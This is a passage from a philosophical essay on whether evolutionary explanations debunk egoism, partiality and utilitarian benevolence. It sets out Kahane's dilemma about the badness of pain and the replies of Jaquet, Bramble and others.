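The argument depends on egoism and benevolence having different origins, which Crisp (2016) denies in *Rossian Pluralism, Egoism, and Pleasure*. He argues that evolution would lead us to expect concern for ourselves and our kin together. An egoist departs from this by caring ultimately about one person, and a utilitarian by caring equally about everyone, so egoism is as well placed as benevolence to resist debunking.

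The biologist J. B. S. Haldane joked that he would not lay down his life for a brother, but would do so for two brothers or eight cousins. By Hamilton's rule, his genes would break even at those numbers. A rule of spreading one's genes as widely as possible would therefore require the sacrifice for three brothers or nine cousins, whereas egoism would not require it of someone who did not care about these relatives.

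Hooker gives a more everyday example, in which Jack, who is too old to father more children, can help his elderly mother, his 33-year-old daughter or himself. Egoism implies that he should help himself. Selection should favour helping his daughter, who is the most likely of the three to pass on his genes. Hooker concludes that evolutionary explanations have to be comparative. Selection would favour people who sacrifice themselves for their descendants over egoists, and egoists over people who sacrifice themselves for strangers.

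Singer and de Lazari-Radek concede that egoism is not the principle we would expect evolution to select, but they argue that it is closer to that principle than universal benevolence is. Staying alive lets a person have more children and help those already born, so pursuing one's own interests normally increases reproductive fitness. Most parents also love their children and are usually worse off when their children suffer, which brings egoism and kin altruism closer together in practice. When self-interest and the interests of kin do conflict, it is often hard to say which choice would spread more genes. It is usually clearer that sacrificing oneself for strangers would not spread one's genes. Our ancestors lived in groups of perhaps 200 at most, and Singer and de Lazari-Radek see no reason why selection should have produced concern for outsiders with whom nobody expected to cooperate.

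De Lazari-Radek and Singer are right about the difference in fitness, but their third condition concerns beliefs. Selection explains why we care a great deal about ourselves, but not the belief that *only* one's own good gives one reasons. Most people do not hold that belief, which implies that a parent should let a child die whenever the parent would be better off. To get from self-concern to egoism, a philosopher has to generalise and remove the exceptions. Crisp suggests that a philosopher could generalise from our limited concern for others in the same way and arrive at benevolence. De Lazari-Radek and Singer can fairly answer that this second generalisation is larger, but that is only a difference of degree, and they seemed to promise a difference in kind when they argued against Sidgwick's egoist.

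The evolutionary explanation fits egoism much less well than it fits the more moderate belief that we may each give some extra weight to ourselves and our families. Almost everyone holds this moderate belief, and it is roughly what we would expect from kin selection. The argument may therefore undermine ordinary partiality more than it undermines the egoism that worried Sidgwick.

### Whether benevolence has a suspect history of its own

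The third condition requires that an intuition have no plausible explanation that bypasses the truth, whether evolutionary or not. Hooker suggests that the utilitarian intuition may have spread because people associated it with a perfectly impartial and benevolent god. Andes (2019), in *Sidgwick's Dualism of Practical Reason, Evolutionary Debunking, and Moral Psychology*, argues more generally that benevolence is also open to debunking, so the debunking argument gives it no advantage over egoism.

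De Lazari-Radek and Singer are willing to use cultural explanations when these suit them. Hooker offered a common-sense principle that evolution does not readily explain, which is that, other things being equal, we should give a large benefit to an old, infertile relative rather than a small one to a young, fertile relative. They reply that this follows from universal benevolence, which always prefers the larger benefit, so the example supports them. They add that if Hooker made the principle partial, so that it favoured the old relative over a stranger who would benefit even more, there would be another explanation for it, since we learn our morals from parents and elders, who have an interest in our favouring them. This suspicion is sensible, but it would be equally sensible to ask who taught people universal benevolence, and why.

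The evidence de Lazari-Radek and Singer offer for the second condition makes the third harder to meet. They cite religious traditions to show that careful thinkers agree on benevolence, but of the explanations for this belief that are unrelated to its truth, religious teaching is the most likely. They need thinkers who reached the principle by reflection rather than absorbing it from a creed, and this is hard to establish for any of the traditions they list.

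Crisp doubts that the agreement exists. These traditions mostly base beneficence on social roles or reciprocity, which is far from an impersonal duty to promote everyone's good. An egoist could also point out that the same traditions generally treat some degree of self-love as reasonable, or even require it. Crisp also suspects that the vast majority of rational people would reject Sidgwick's view that we owe our own children no more than we owe other children, so most careful thinkers could easily turn out to favour partiality.

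Andes also argues that debunking is irrelevant to the dualism. Sidgwick's test gives this some support, since nobody has shown that the causes of our belief in egoism tend to make it false. De Lazari-Radek and Singer require less to debunk a belief, and their test is more sensible. But failing it only makes a belief less credible. In the case of egoism, that is enough to favour benevolence, but it does not prove that self-interest gives us no reasons.

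### The appeal to self-evidence

Aubé Beaudoin challenges the claim that egoism and benevolence are self-evident. Understanding a self-evident proposition is supposed to be enough to justify believing it. But when de Lazari-Radek and Singer defend benevolence, they add that careful thinkers agree on it and that evolution does not explain it. He concludes that understanding the principle is not enough to justify believing it, because we infer its reliability from these further beliefs. He draws on Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, who holds that a belief needs independent confirmation when the believer is partial, when people disagree, or when emotion, illusion or an unreliable source may have influenced it. Moral beliefs are subject to all of these problems.

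Intuitionists reply that we can have two sorts of justification for the same proposition, and that checking an intuition does not mean we had no grounds for it before. De Lazari-Radek and Singer add that debunkers also need self-evidence, because the premises of their argument must ultimately rest on something we accept without inference. This is a fair answer to someone who rejects all non-inferential justification, but not to someone who accepts it in logic and rejects it only in ethics.

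Aubé Beaudoin's examples of witches and slaves are more troublesome. People once found it highly credible that witches should burn and that masters should beat disobedient slaves. Evolution probably explains neither belief, and nobody now thinks this counts in their favour. De Lazari-Radek and Singer can reply that culture explains the beliefs, so they fail the third condition. The examples still show that the absence of an evolutionary explanation counts for little by itself, and that the argument depends heavily on reflection and agreement.

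He also sees a coincidence in the match between our evolved dispositions and the subjects of morality. Selection gave us tendencies towards altruism, reciprocity and blame, and every moral theory deals with these. If benevolence is independent of such tendencies, this overlap needs explaining. An anti-realist can explain it by saying that moral concepts developed from the tendencies. A realist can reply that creatures that live together will develop feelings about how others treat them, and that any moral truths about living together would have the same subject, whether or not the feelings were accurate.

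He advises realists to accept a real connection between natural selection and moral truth. They could say that evolved altruism came close enough to the truth for reason to work out the rest. De Lazari-Radek and Singer can hardly take this advice, because it would restore some credibility to the partial feelings they want to discredit.

### Parfit's shipwreck and Crisp's change of mind

Sidgwick assumed that if egoism and benevolence are both rational, it must be rational to follow either. Crisp and Derek Parfit point out that he overlooked the possibility that each principle might give us reasons that carry weight without always being decisive. Parfit imagines a shipwreck in which you can save either yourself or a stranger who has somewhat longer to live. Saving yourself makes the outcome only slightly worse, so in his view you have a weak moral reason to save the stranger and a strong self-interested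 reason to save yourself.

Singer and de Lazari-Radek reject this way of weighing the two. They argue that the stranger's additional years count for more than yours from an impartial standpoint, and that your reason looks stronger only because you are judging from your own. They report Parfit's reply that your own standpoint is the one you actually have, and that it is harder to believe you should ignore this fact. They answer that the evolutionary argument makes the impartial standpoint more likely to be the rational one, and that Parfit can oppose it only with intuitions they have already debunked. Since these intuitions are moderately partial, evolution explains them better than it explains pure egoism. But intuitions that have lost some of their reliability may still have some left, and Parfit needs to show only that self-interest counts for something.

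By December 2025 Crisp had moved some way towards de Lazari-Radek and Singer's contrast between universal benevolence and egoism, for reasons that have little to do with evolution. He starts from a modest principle that if nothing else is at stake, we have a reason to bring about as much happiness as we can. To those who object that maximising happiness may be unjust, he offers a choice between two acts that involve the same injustice, one of which produces more happiness. He thinks no reasonable person would deny that there is a reason to prefer that one. He then considers two outcomes that differ only in whether I do better and an innocent stranger worse, or the reverse. Crisp is less sure that I have a reason to prefer the outcome that favours me. The first choice depends on how much value there is and the second on who gets it, and he finds identity a less secure basis for a rational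 judgement. He suggests that if we met beings on another planet who threw value away for no reason, we would doubt their rationality more than that of beings who gave their own interests no special weight.

He also thinks that egoism depends on a common-sense view of personal identity. If a person is only a connected series of experiences, as Hume held, an egoist can still aim to make that series go as well as possible. Crisp now has more sympathy for a Buddhist view on which no self persists through time. Egoism is much harder to make sense of on that view, because there is nobody whose future good I could promote. But the view also creates a problem for utilitarians. If there are only momentary experiences, Crisp expects judgements about which events would be better to replace talk of actions and reasons. Those judgements can still favour more happiness over less, but they don't answer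 Sidgwick's question about what we have most reason to do.

Crisp's principle is also weaker than de Lazari-Radek and Singer's conclusion, because it holds only when other things are equal. Rights, desert or partiality could still outweigh happiness. And he no longer thinks he is entitled to rely even on what seems true to him. Philosophers as well informed and careful as he is disagree about egoism, utilitarianism and deontology, and he sees no good reason to think himself better placed than them. He recommends that they all suspend judgement and turn for now to the origins of morality and how we could have moral knowledge. De Lazari-Radek and Singer cannot easily dismiss this, because their second condition makes agreement among careful thinkers a mark of reliability. Many such thinkers agree that the good of strangers gives us reasons, but far fewer agree that nothing else does.

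## Whether the argument also undermines utilitarianism

Utilitarians need more than the claim that everyone's good counts equally. It also has to be true that people's good matters at all, and we have to know what it consists in. Natural selection may have shaped our beliefs about both. If an evolutionary history discredits partiality, it may discredit these beliefs too.

### Other histories of benevolence

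Tersman (2007), in *Fresh Air?*, argued that debunking also undermines the "rational intuitions" on which Singer relied in 2005. He grants that natural selection did not give us a love of humanity in general. But he thinks we can still explain the belief that everyone's good counts equally without assuming that the belief is true.

One explanation is cultural. Singer attributes intuitions about suicide and euthanasia to our Christian past, and Tersman points out that the same past could explain universal benevolence. Early Christians taught that love should reach beyond family and tribe. In the third century Bishop Cyprian of Carthage told his congregation that there was nothing remarkable in cherishing only their own people. The Roman Empire had brought together people with different gods and languages, so a morality without ethnic boundaries was useful there, and this probably helped Christianity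 to spread. This explanation would work even if strangers did not really matter as much as friends.

Tersman's other explanation begins with the aversion to pain and death that natural selection gave our ancestors. We express this aversion by judging that our own pain is bad. We then look for consistency, as we do when we reason about anything. If my pain is bad, I need some relevant difference between us to deny that yours is bad too. I can't find one, because pain hurts no less when somebody else feels it, so I conclude that all pain matters equally. Singer had stressed that such conclusions are reasoned. Tersman replies that reasoning doesn't justify a conclusion if it starts from an unfounded belief, since someone who believes in angels can also reason about how many of them can dance on the point of a needle.

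He therefore asks for positive evidence that an intuition is reliable. We trust our judgements of colour because we can explain how light reflected from a red surface into the eye produces the belief that the surface is red. Tersman doubts that anyone can give a similar account of moral facts, and fears that without one we have no justified moral beliefs. This standard may be too high, since we trust arithmetic without being able to explain how numbers cause our beliefs about them. His story about pain is harder to dismiss. But the steps from my pain to yours look like good reasoning, so a utilitarian can welcome the story if we know that the judgement it starts from is true.

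Guy Kahane widened the charge in 2011. He argued that evolutionary debunking presupposes moral realism, because evolution could hardly have led us away from moral truths that depend on our own attitudes. He also argued that selective debunking tends to become global, because evolution has influenced so much of what we value.

The claim about realism is awkward for Greene, who is not a realist. It means he can use the evolutionary argument against rationalist deontologists, but not against deontologists who share his doubts about moral truth. Against them he can still argue that people readily disown the influence of personal force on their judgments, but that argument would work just as well if the influence did not come from evolution. Richard Joyce thinks that evolution might discredit moral beliefs even on some anti-realist views. To rely on this, Greene would have to show that his own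 view is one of these, and that consequentialism does better on it than deontology.

### Kahane's dilemma

Kahane (2014), in *Evolution and Impartiality*, makes this objection to de Lazari-Radek and Singer. He grants, for the sake of argument, that evolution explains partiality but not universal benevolence. But we cannot act on universal benevolence until we know what is good for people. De Lazari-Radek and Singer admit that the principle is "empty of content" without a theory of well-being. To help a stranger, for example, I need to know something about what is good or bad for her, such as that her pain is bad for her.

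Few beliefs have a plainer evolutionary explanation than the belief that pain is bad. Street asks us to imagine a creature that enjoyed the feeling of its bones breaking, which would leave fewer descendants than creatures that hated the feeling. This explanation requires much less speculation than any account of how our ancestors came to think about strangers. The table applies de Lazari-Radek and Singer's three conditions for trusting an intuition to the four beliefs in dispute.

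| Belief | Does it seem self-evident on reflection? | Do careful thinkers agree on it? | Is it free of explanations that bypass the truth? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone's good matters equally | Yes, to Sidgwick | Disputed | Selection does not directly explain it, but religion might |
| I have reason to promote only my own good | Yes, to Sidgwick | Some do | Doubtful: selection explains self-concern, but not the word "only" |
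| I owe more to my own children than to others | Yes, to most people, but not to Sidgwick | Many do | No: kin selection explains it |
| Pain is bad for whoever feels it | Yes, to almost everyone | Almost all do | No: creatures that hated pain avoided injury |

The belief that pain is bad meets the first two conditions, reflection and agreement, better than any of the other beliefs, but it does as badly on the third as partiality to kin. Kahane notes that, strictly speaking, an intuition that fails the third condition merely lacks one ground for trust. But de Lazari-Radek and Singer's attack on partiality works only if failing that condition counts against an intuition, and then it also counts against the belief that pain is bad. They could reply that this belief remains credible because reflection and agreement support it so strongly. Partiality to kin would then keep much of its credibility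 too, since most people are also convinced of it.

Kahane's dilemma is therefore that if an evolutionary explanation is enough to undermine a belief, we lose the belief that pain is bad as well as the belief in partiality, and if it is not enough, we keep both.

If we accept the first alternative, we know that we should impartially promote whatever is good for people, but we have no reason to think that pleasure is good or pain bad. Theories of well-being that evolution does not readily explain might survive, such as the view that the good life consists in ascetic contemplation or celibate communion with God. A utilitarian could try to maximise contemplation or communion, and would see nothing bad in suffering itself. Kahane expects de Lazari-Radek and Singer to reject such a utilitarianism, as he does. Their only plausible reason would be their conviction that suffering is bad, and Singer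 has spent much of his career criticising people who reject theories because of such convictions.

### Five ways out

A utilitarian might deny that evolution explains why we think pain is bad. Kahane considers this hopeless and adds that de Lazari-Radek and Singer are badly placed to try it. A tendency to put oneself first affects behaviour only in a creature that has some idea of what is good for it. So if selection favoured that tendency, it favoured it together with beliefs about pain, pleasure and death. An evolutionary explanation of partiality therefore also explains our belief that pain is bad.

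Another possibility is that evolution pushed us towards this belief and reason independently confirms it, as Derek Parfit seems to have held. Kahane answers that many people think reason confirms partiality too. If de Lazari-Radek and Singer reply that these people mistake an evolved feeling for an insight, someone can say the same about pain. They might insist that we would reject partiality on careful reflection, but if reflection alone can show that partiality is mistaken, they don't need the evolutionary argument. Crisp agreed in 2025 that anyone can appeal to self-evidence, even to defend kin altruism against debunking. He adds that if a belief in special duties needs a better justification than strong feeling, so does a belief in universal benevolence. His own modest principle about producing happiness does not help with Kahane's problem, since it assumes that happiness is good.

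Knut Skarsaune's reply to Street, which de Lazari-Radek and Singer mention in a footnote, considers two cases. If pain is bad, then selection gave us a true belief when it made us think so, even though it favoured the belief for its usefulness. If pain is not bad, then our values are badly mistaken, but that would be so whatever their history, and realists never denied that we could be mistaken. Philosophers call his account of the first case a third-factor explanation, because it allows a belief to match the truth although neither produced the other.

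Skarsaune's reply shows that we could be right about pain, but we can conclude that we are right only by assuming that pain is bad. Some philosophers defend such assumptions by arguing that nobody can show that perception or mathematics is reliable without relying on perceptual or mathematical beliefs. Kahane leaves the matter open because it makes no difference to his argument. If we may assume that pain is bad, a mother may assume that she owes more to her own children, and add that selection gave her a true belief when it favoured devoted parents. A utilitarian can object that the assumption about pain is much more certain. It is, but the argument would then depend on how sure we feel, and de Lazari-Radek and Singer appealed to evolution to discredit some of the things we feel sure of.

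Giving up realism would also preserve the claim that pain is bad. Singer once told Kahane that he would be inclined to accept some form of anti-realism if he could not answer the evolutionary argument against realism. But without realism, the evolutionary origin of partiality would no longer discredit it, and benevolence would become hard to defend on any view that bases moral truth on our actual attitudes, which are mostly partial. Kahane suspects that even de Lazari-Radek and Singer would sooner give up benevolence than the claim that pain is bad.

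An anti-realist might try to keep benevolence by making moral truth depend on what an ideally informed and impartial observer would approve of. *Evolution and utilitarianism* (Jaquet 2018) explains why this does not help. Anti-realists escape the evolutionary problem because, on their view, our moral beliefs describe attitudes we actually have. We do not have the attitudes of an impartial observer, and selection did not produce them, so it is again unclear how our evolved judgements could be accurate. Hare's view that moral judgements are prescriptions offers a route to utilitarianism without realism, but it does not support the claim that evolution led partial people away from the moral truth.

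The last reply appeals to what pain is like. When I burn my hand, I seem to be directly aware that the feeling is bad, and no theory about my ancestors could make me doubt it. Kahane finds it plausible that pain is bad because of how it feels, though he notes that Sidgwick, on a common reading, disagreed. But Kahane distinguishes being aware of the pain from being aware of its badness. De Lazari-Radek and Singer regard ethical truths as objective truths that we grasp by reason, and it is unclear how introspection could reveal such truths. Selection would also have given us a strong disposition to judge pain bad whenever we feel it, so we can't be confident that the judgement comes from introspection.

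These difficulties are real, but this escape has an advantage that the others lack. If it works, it protects the belief that pain is bad without also protecting partiality, because hardly anyone claims to discover duties to their children by introspection. It would also turn Tersman's story about benevolence into a defence of benevolence, because if I know that my own pain is bad, and nothing relevant distinguishes it from yours, I have good reason to think that yours is bad too. But de Lazari-Radek and Singer would have to accept a source of moral knowledge besides reason, and explain how it works.

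Kahane also briefly considers the idea that "pain is bad" is true by definition. He rejects it because we can understand someone who denies that pain is bad, and because a convention about words could not make pain awful.

### De Lazari-Radek and Singer's replies

In their 2012 article, de Lazari-Radek and Singer foresaw part of the problem. They wrote that if evolution could debunk every theory of well-being, this would show only that no theory could claim an advantage over its rivals by escaping debunking, not that all of them were false. Kahane replies with the example of cult members who disagree about what makes their leader great. If they learn that they admire him only because they were brainwashed, they should conclude that they have no reason to think him great at all, rather than resume their disagreement on equal terms. Jaquet adds that the theories are not on equal terms, because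 ascetic ones escape debunking. The 2012 reply also relies on the assumption that a debunked belief keeps whatever other support it had, and a defender of partiality could make the same assumption.

The 2014 book has a better reply, which is that pain already motivates us to avoid it, so an animal gains nothing by also believing that pain is bad, and selection would not have favoured the belief. The belief that incest is wrong is different, because some people are attracted to members of their family and the belief helps them to resist. Jaquet doubts this contrast, because most people feel strong disgust at incest without needing a belief about it, while some masochists seek pain. He also points out that the belief about pain could be a by-product of selection. If selection made us hate pain, and the hatred led us to judge it bad, the judgement still has a source that does not track the truth.

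A defender of partiality could use the 2014 reply unchanged. Most parents love their children and look after them without consulting any principle, so the belief that they have special duties would bring little reproductive advantage. De Lazari-Radek and Singer could answer that the belief helps when love fails, or that it grows out of love, which selection favoured. The second answer is plausible, but Jaquet says the same about the belief that pain is bad.

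In their 2016 reply to critics, Singer and de Lazari-Radek discuss the nature of pleasure again, but not Kahane's dilemma. Singer wrote in 2025 that answering critics is no longer the best use of his time, and he invited younger philosophers who share his views to do it.

### Bramble on why injuries hurt

Bramble (2017), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments and Our Shared Hatred of Pain*, agrees that a creature that already hates pain gains little by believing that pain is bad. The belief might even do harm, if it made the creature so intent on relief that it neglected its young. But he accepts that the belief may be a by-product of the hatred, so he also tries to explain the hatred. Kahane and Street assume that injuries already hurt and that selection then made us hate the pain. Bramble suggests that early creatures may instead have hated pain before injuries caused it. A mutation that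 made injury painful would then have kept its bearers out of danger, and selection would have spread it. On this account, selection explains why injuries hurt but not why we hate pain. Bramble proposes that we hate it because it is bad, and that even very simple creatures could in some way be aware of this.

Bramble admits that the two might have evolved together. An aversion to a single feeling, which many kinds of danger produce, is a simpler safeguard than a separate aversion to each danger. If they did evolve together, the debunking explanation succeeds. Bramble finds that explanation implausible because any feeling could have served this purpose, whereas pain seems to deserve our hatred. There are many things we don't want to happen but don't find awful in the way that pain is awful.

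This is a weak reason to choose one history over the other. Pain may be so unlike a mild dislike because a warning that creatures could easily ignore would have protected them less. Bramble also has to suppose that creatures could feel pain, and hated it, before injury caused it, and he does not say what caused it then.

A defender of partiality could tell a similar story, in which parents first perceived that their children had a special claim on them and selection then exploited their devotion, but this is less convincing because kin selection already explains why devotion should be strongest towards close relatives. If Bramble's account were true, it would therefore separate the badness of pain from partiality. But it fits badly with de Lazari-Radek and Singer's view that we grasp moral truths only as a side effect of reasoning, because Bramble thinks recognising the value of pleasure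 and pain was an essential part of what made reasoning useful.

### Jaquet's mixed view

Jaquet gives up realism about well-being but keeps it about morality. On this view, universal benevolence is still an objective truth that we grasp by reason, but what is good for a person depends on that person's attitudes. Selection made us want pleasure, and we believe pleasure is good for us because we know we want it. If selection had made us want pain, pain would have been good for us and we would have been right to think so. The evolutionary origin of our belief that pleasure is good for us is therefore no reason to doubt it.

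Preference utilitarians can accept this, since they already identify well-being with the satisfaction of desires. Whether hedonists can accept it depends on what pleasure is. If a pleasure is any experience we have a favourable attitude towards, hedonism fits Jaquet's view. If it is a distinctive sensation, hedonism implies that the sensation is good even for people who do not want it, and so faces the evolutionary problem again. Singer and de Lazari-Radek have not settled which account is right. In 2016 they conceded that pleasure may be a single kind of feeling, a "hedonic gloss" that the brain adds to other sensations. They acknowledged that they would then have to explain why this feeling is good for someone who does not desire it, and said that the problem needed more work.

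Jaquet considers the objection that his view still rests on an objective claim. Even if knowledge is good for me because I want it, my desires don't make it true that getting what I want is good for me. He replies that this general claim probably did not evolve. Our desires already move us, so a further desire to have them satisfied would have added little evolutionary advantage, and selection might even have favoured wanting to frustrate some of them, such as a desire for a friend's partner. He thinks we reached the general claim by reasoning from examples such as pleasure and health. Yet he had argued against the 2014 book that indirect products of selection are open to debunking too. Our beliefs about the examples come from evolved desires, and those desires make the beliefs true only if well-being depends on attitudes, which is the point at issue.

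Jaquet has independent evidence for his view of well-being, without which the retreat would be ad hoc. Someone who learned that religious belief had evolved could not rescue that belief by deciding that God's omniscience depends on our attitudes. Jaquet relies on Peter Railton's argument that nothing can be intrinsically good for a person if it would not appeal to that person even when they were rational and informed. Morality seems different, because we would have to look into Charles Manson's mind to know whether his career as a murderer was good for him, but not to know that it was wrong.

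An egoist can accept all of this. Egoism and benevolence both lack content without an account of well-being, and Jaquet's account supplies it for both. He also cites Kant's view that duties of prudence depend on our ends while moral duties do not. But if my ends give me prudential duties, they give me reasons that are not impartial, and a parent could claim that loving a child gives reasons of the same kind. Jaquet aims to defend utilitarianism as a theory of right and wrong, so he can accept such reasons alongside it. De Lazari-Radek and Singer cannot, because they hold that all reasons for action are impartial.
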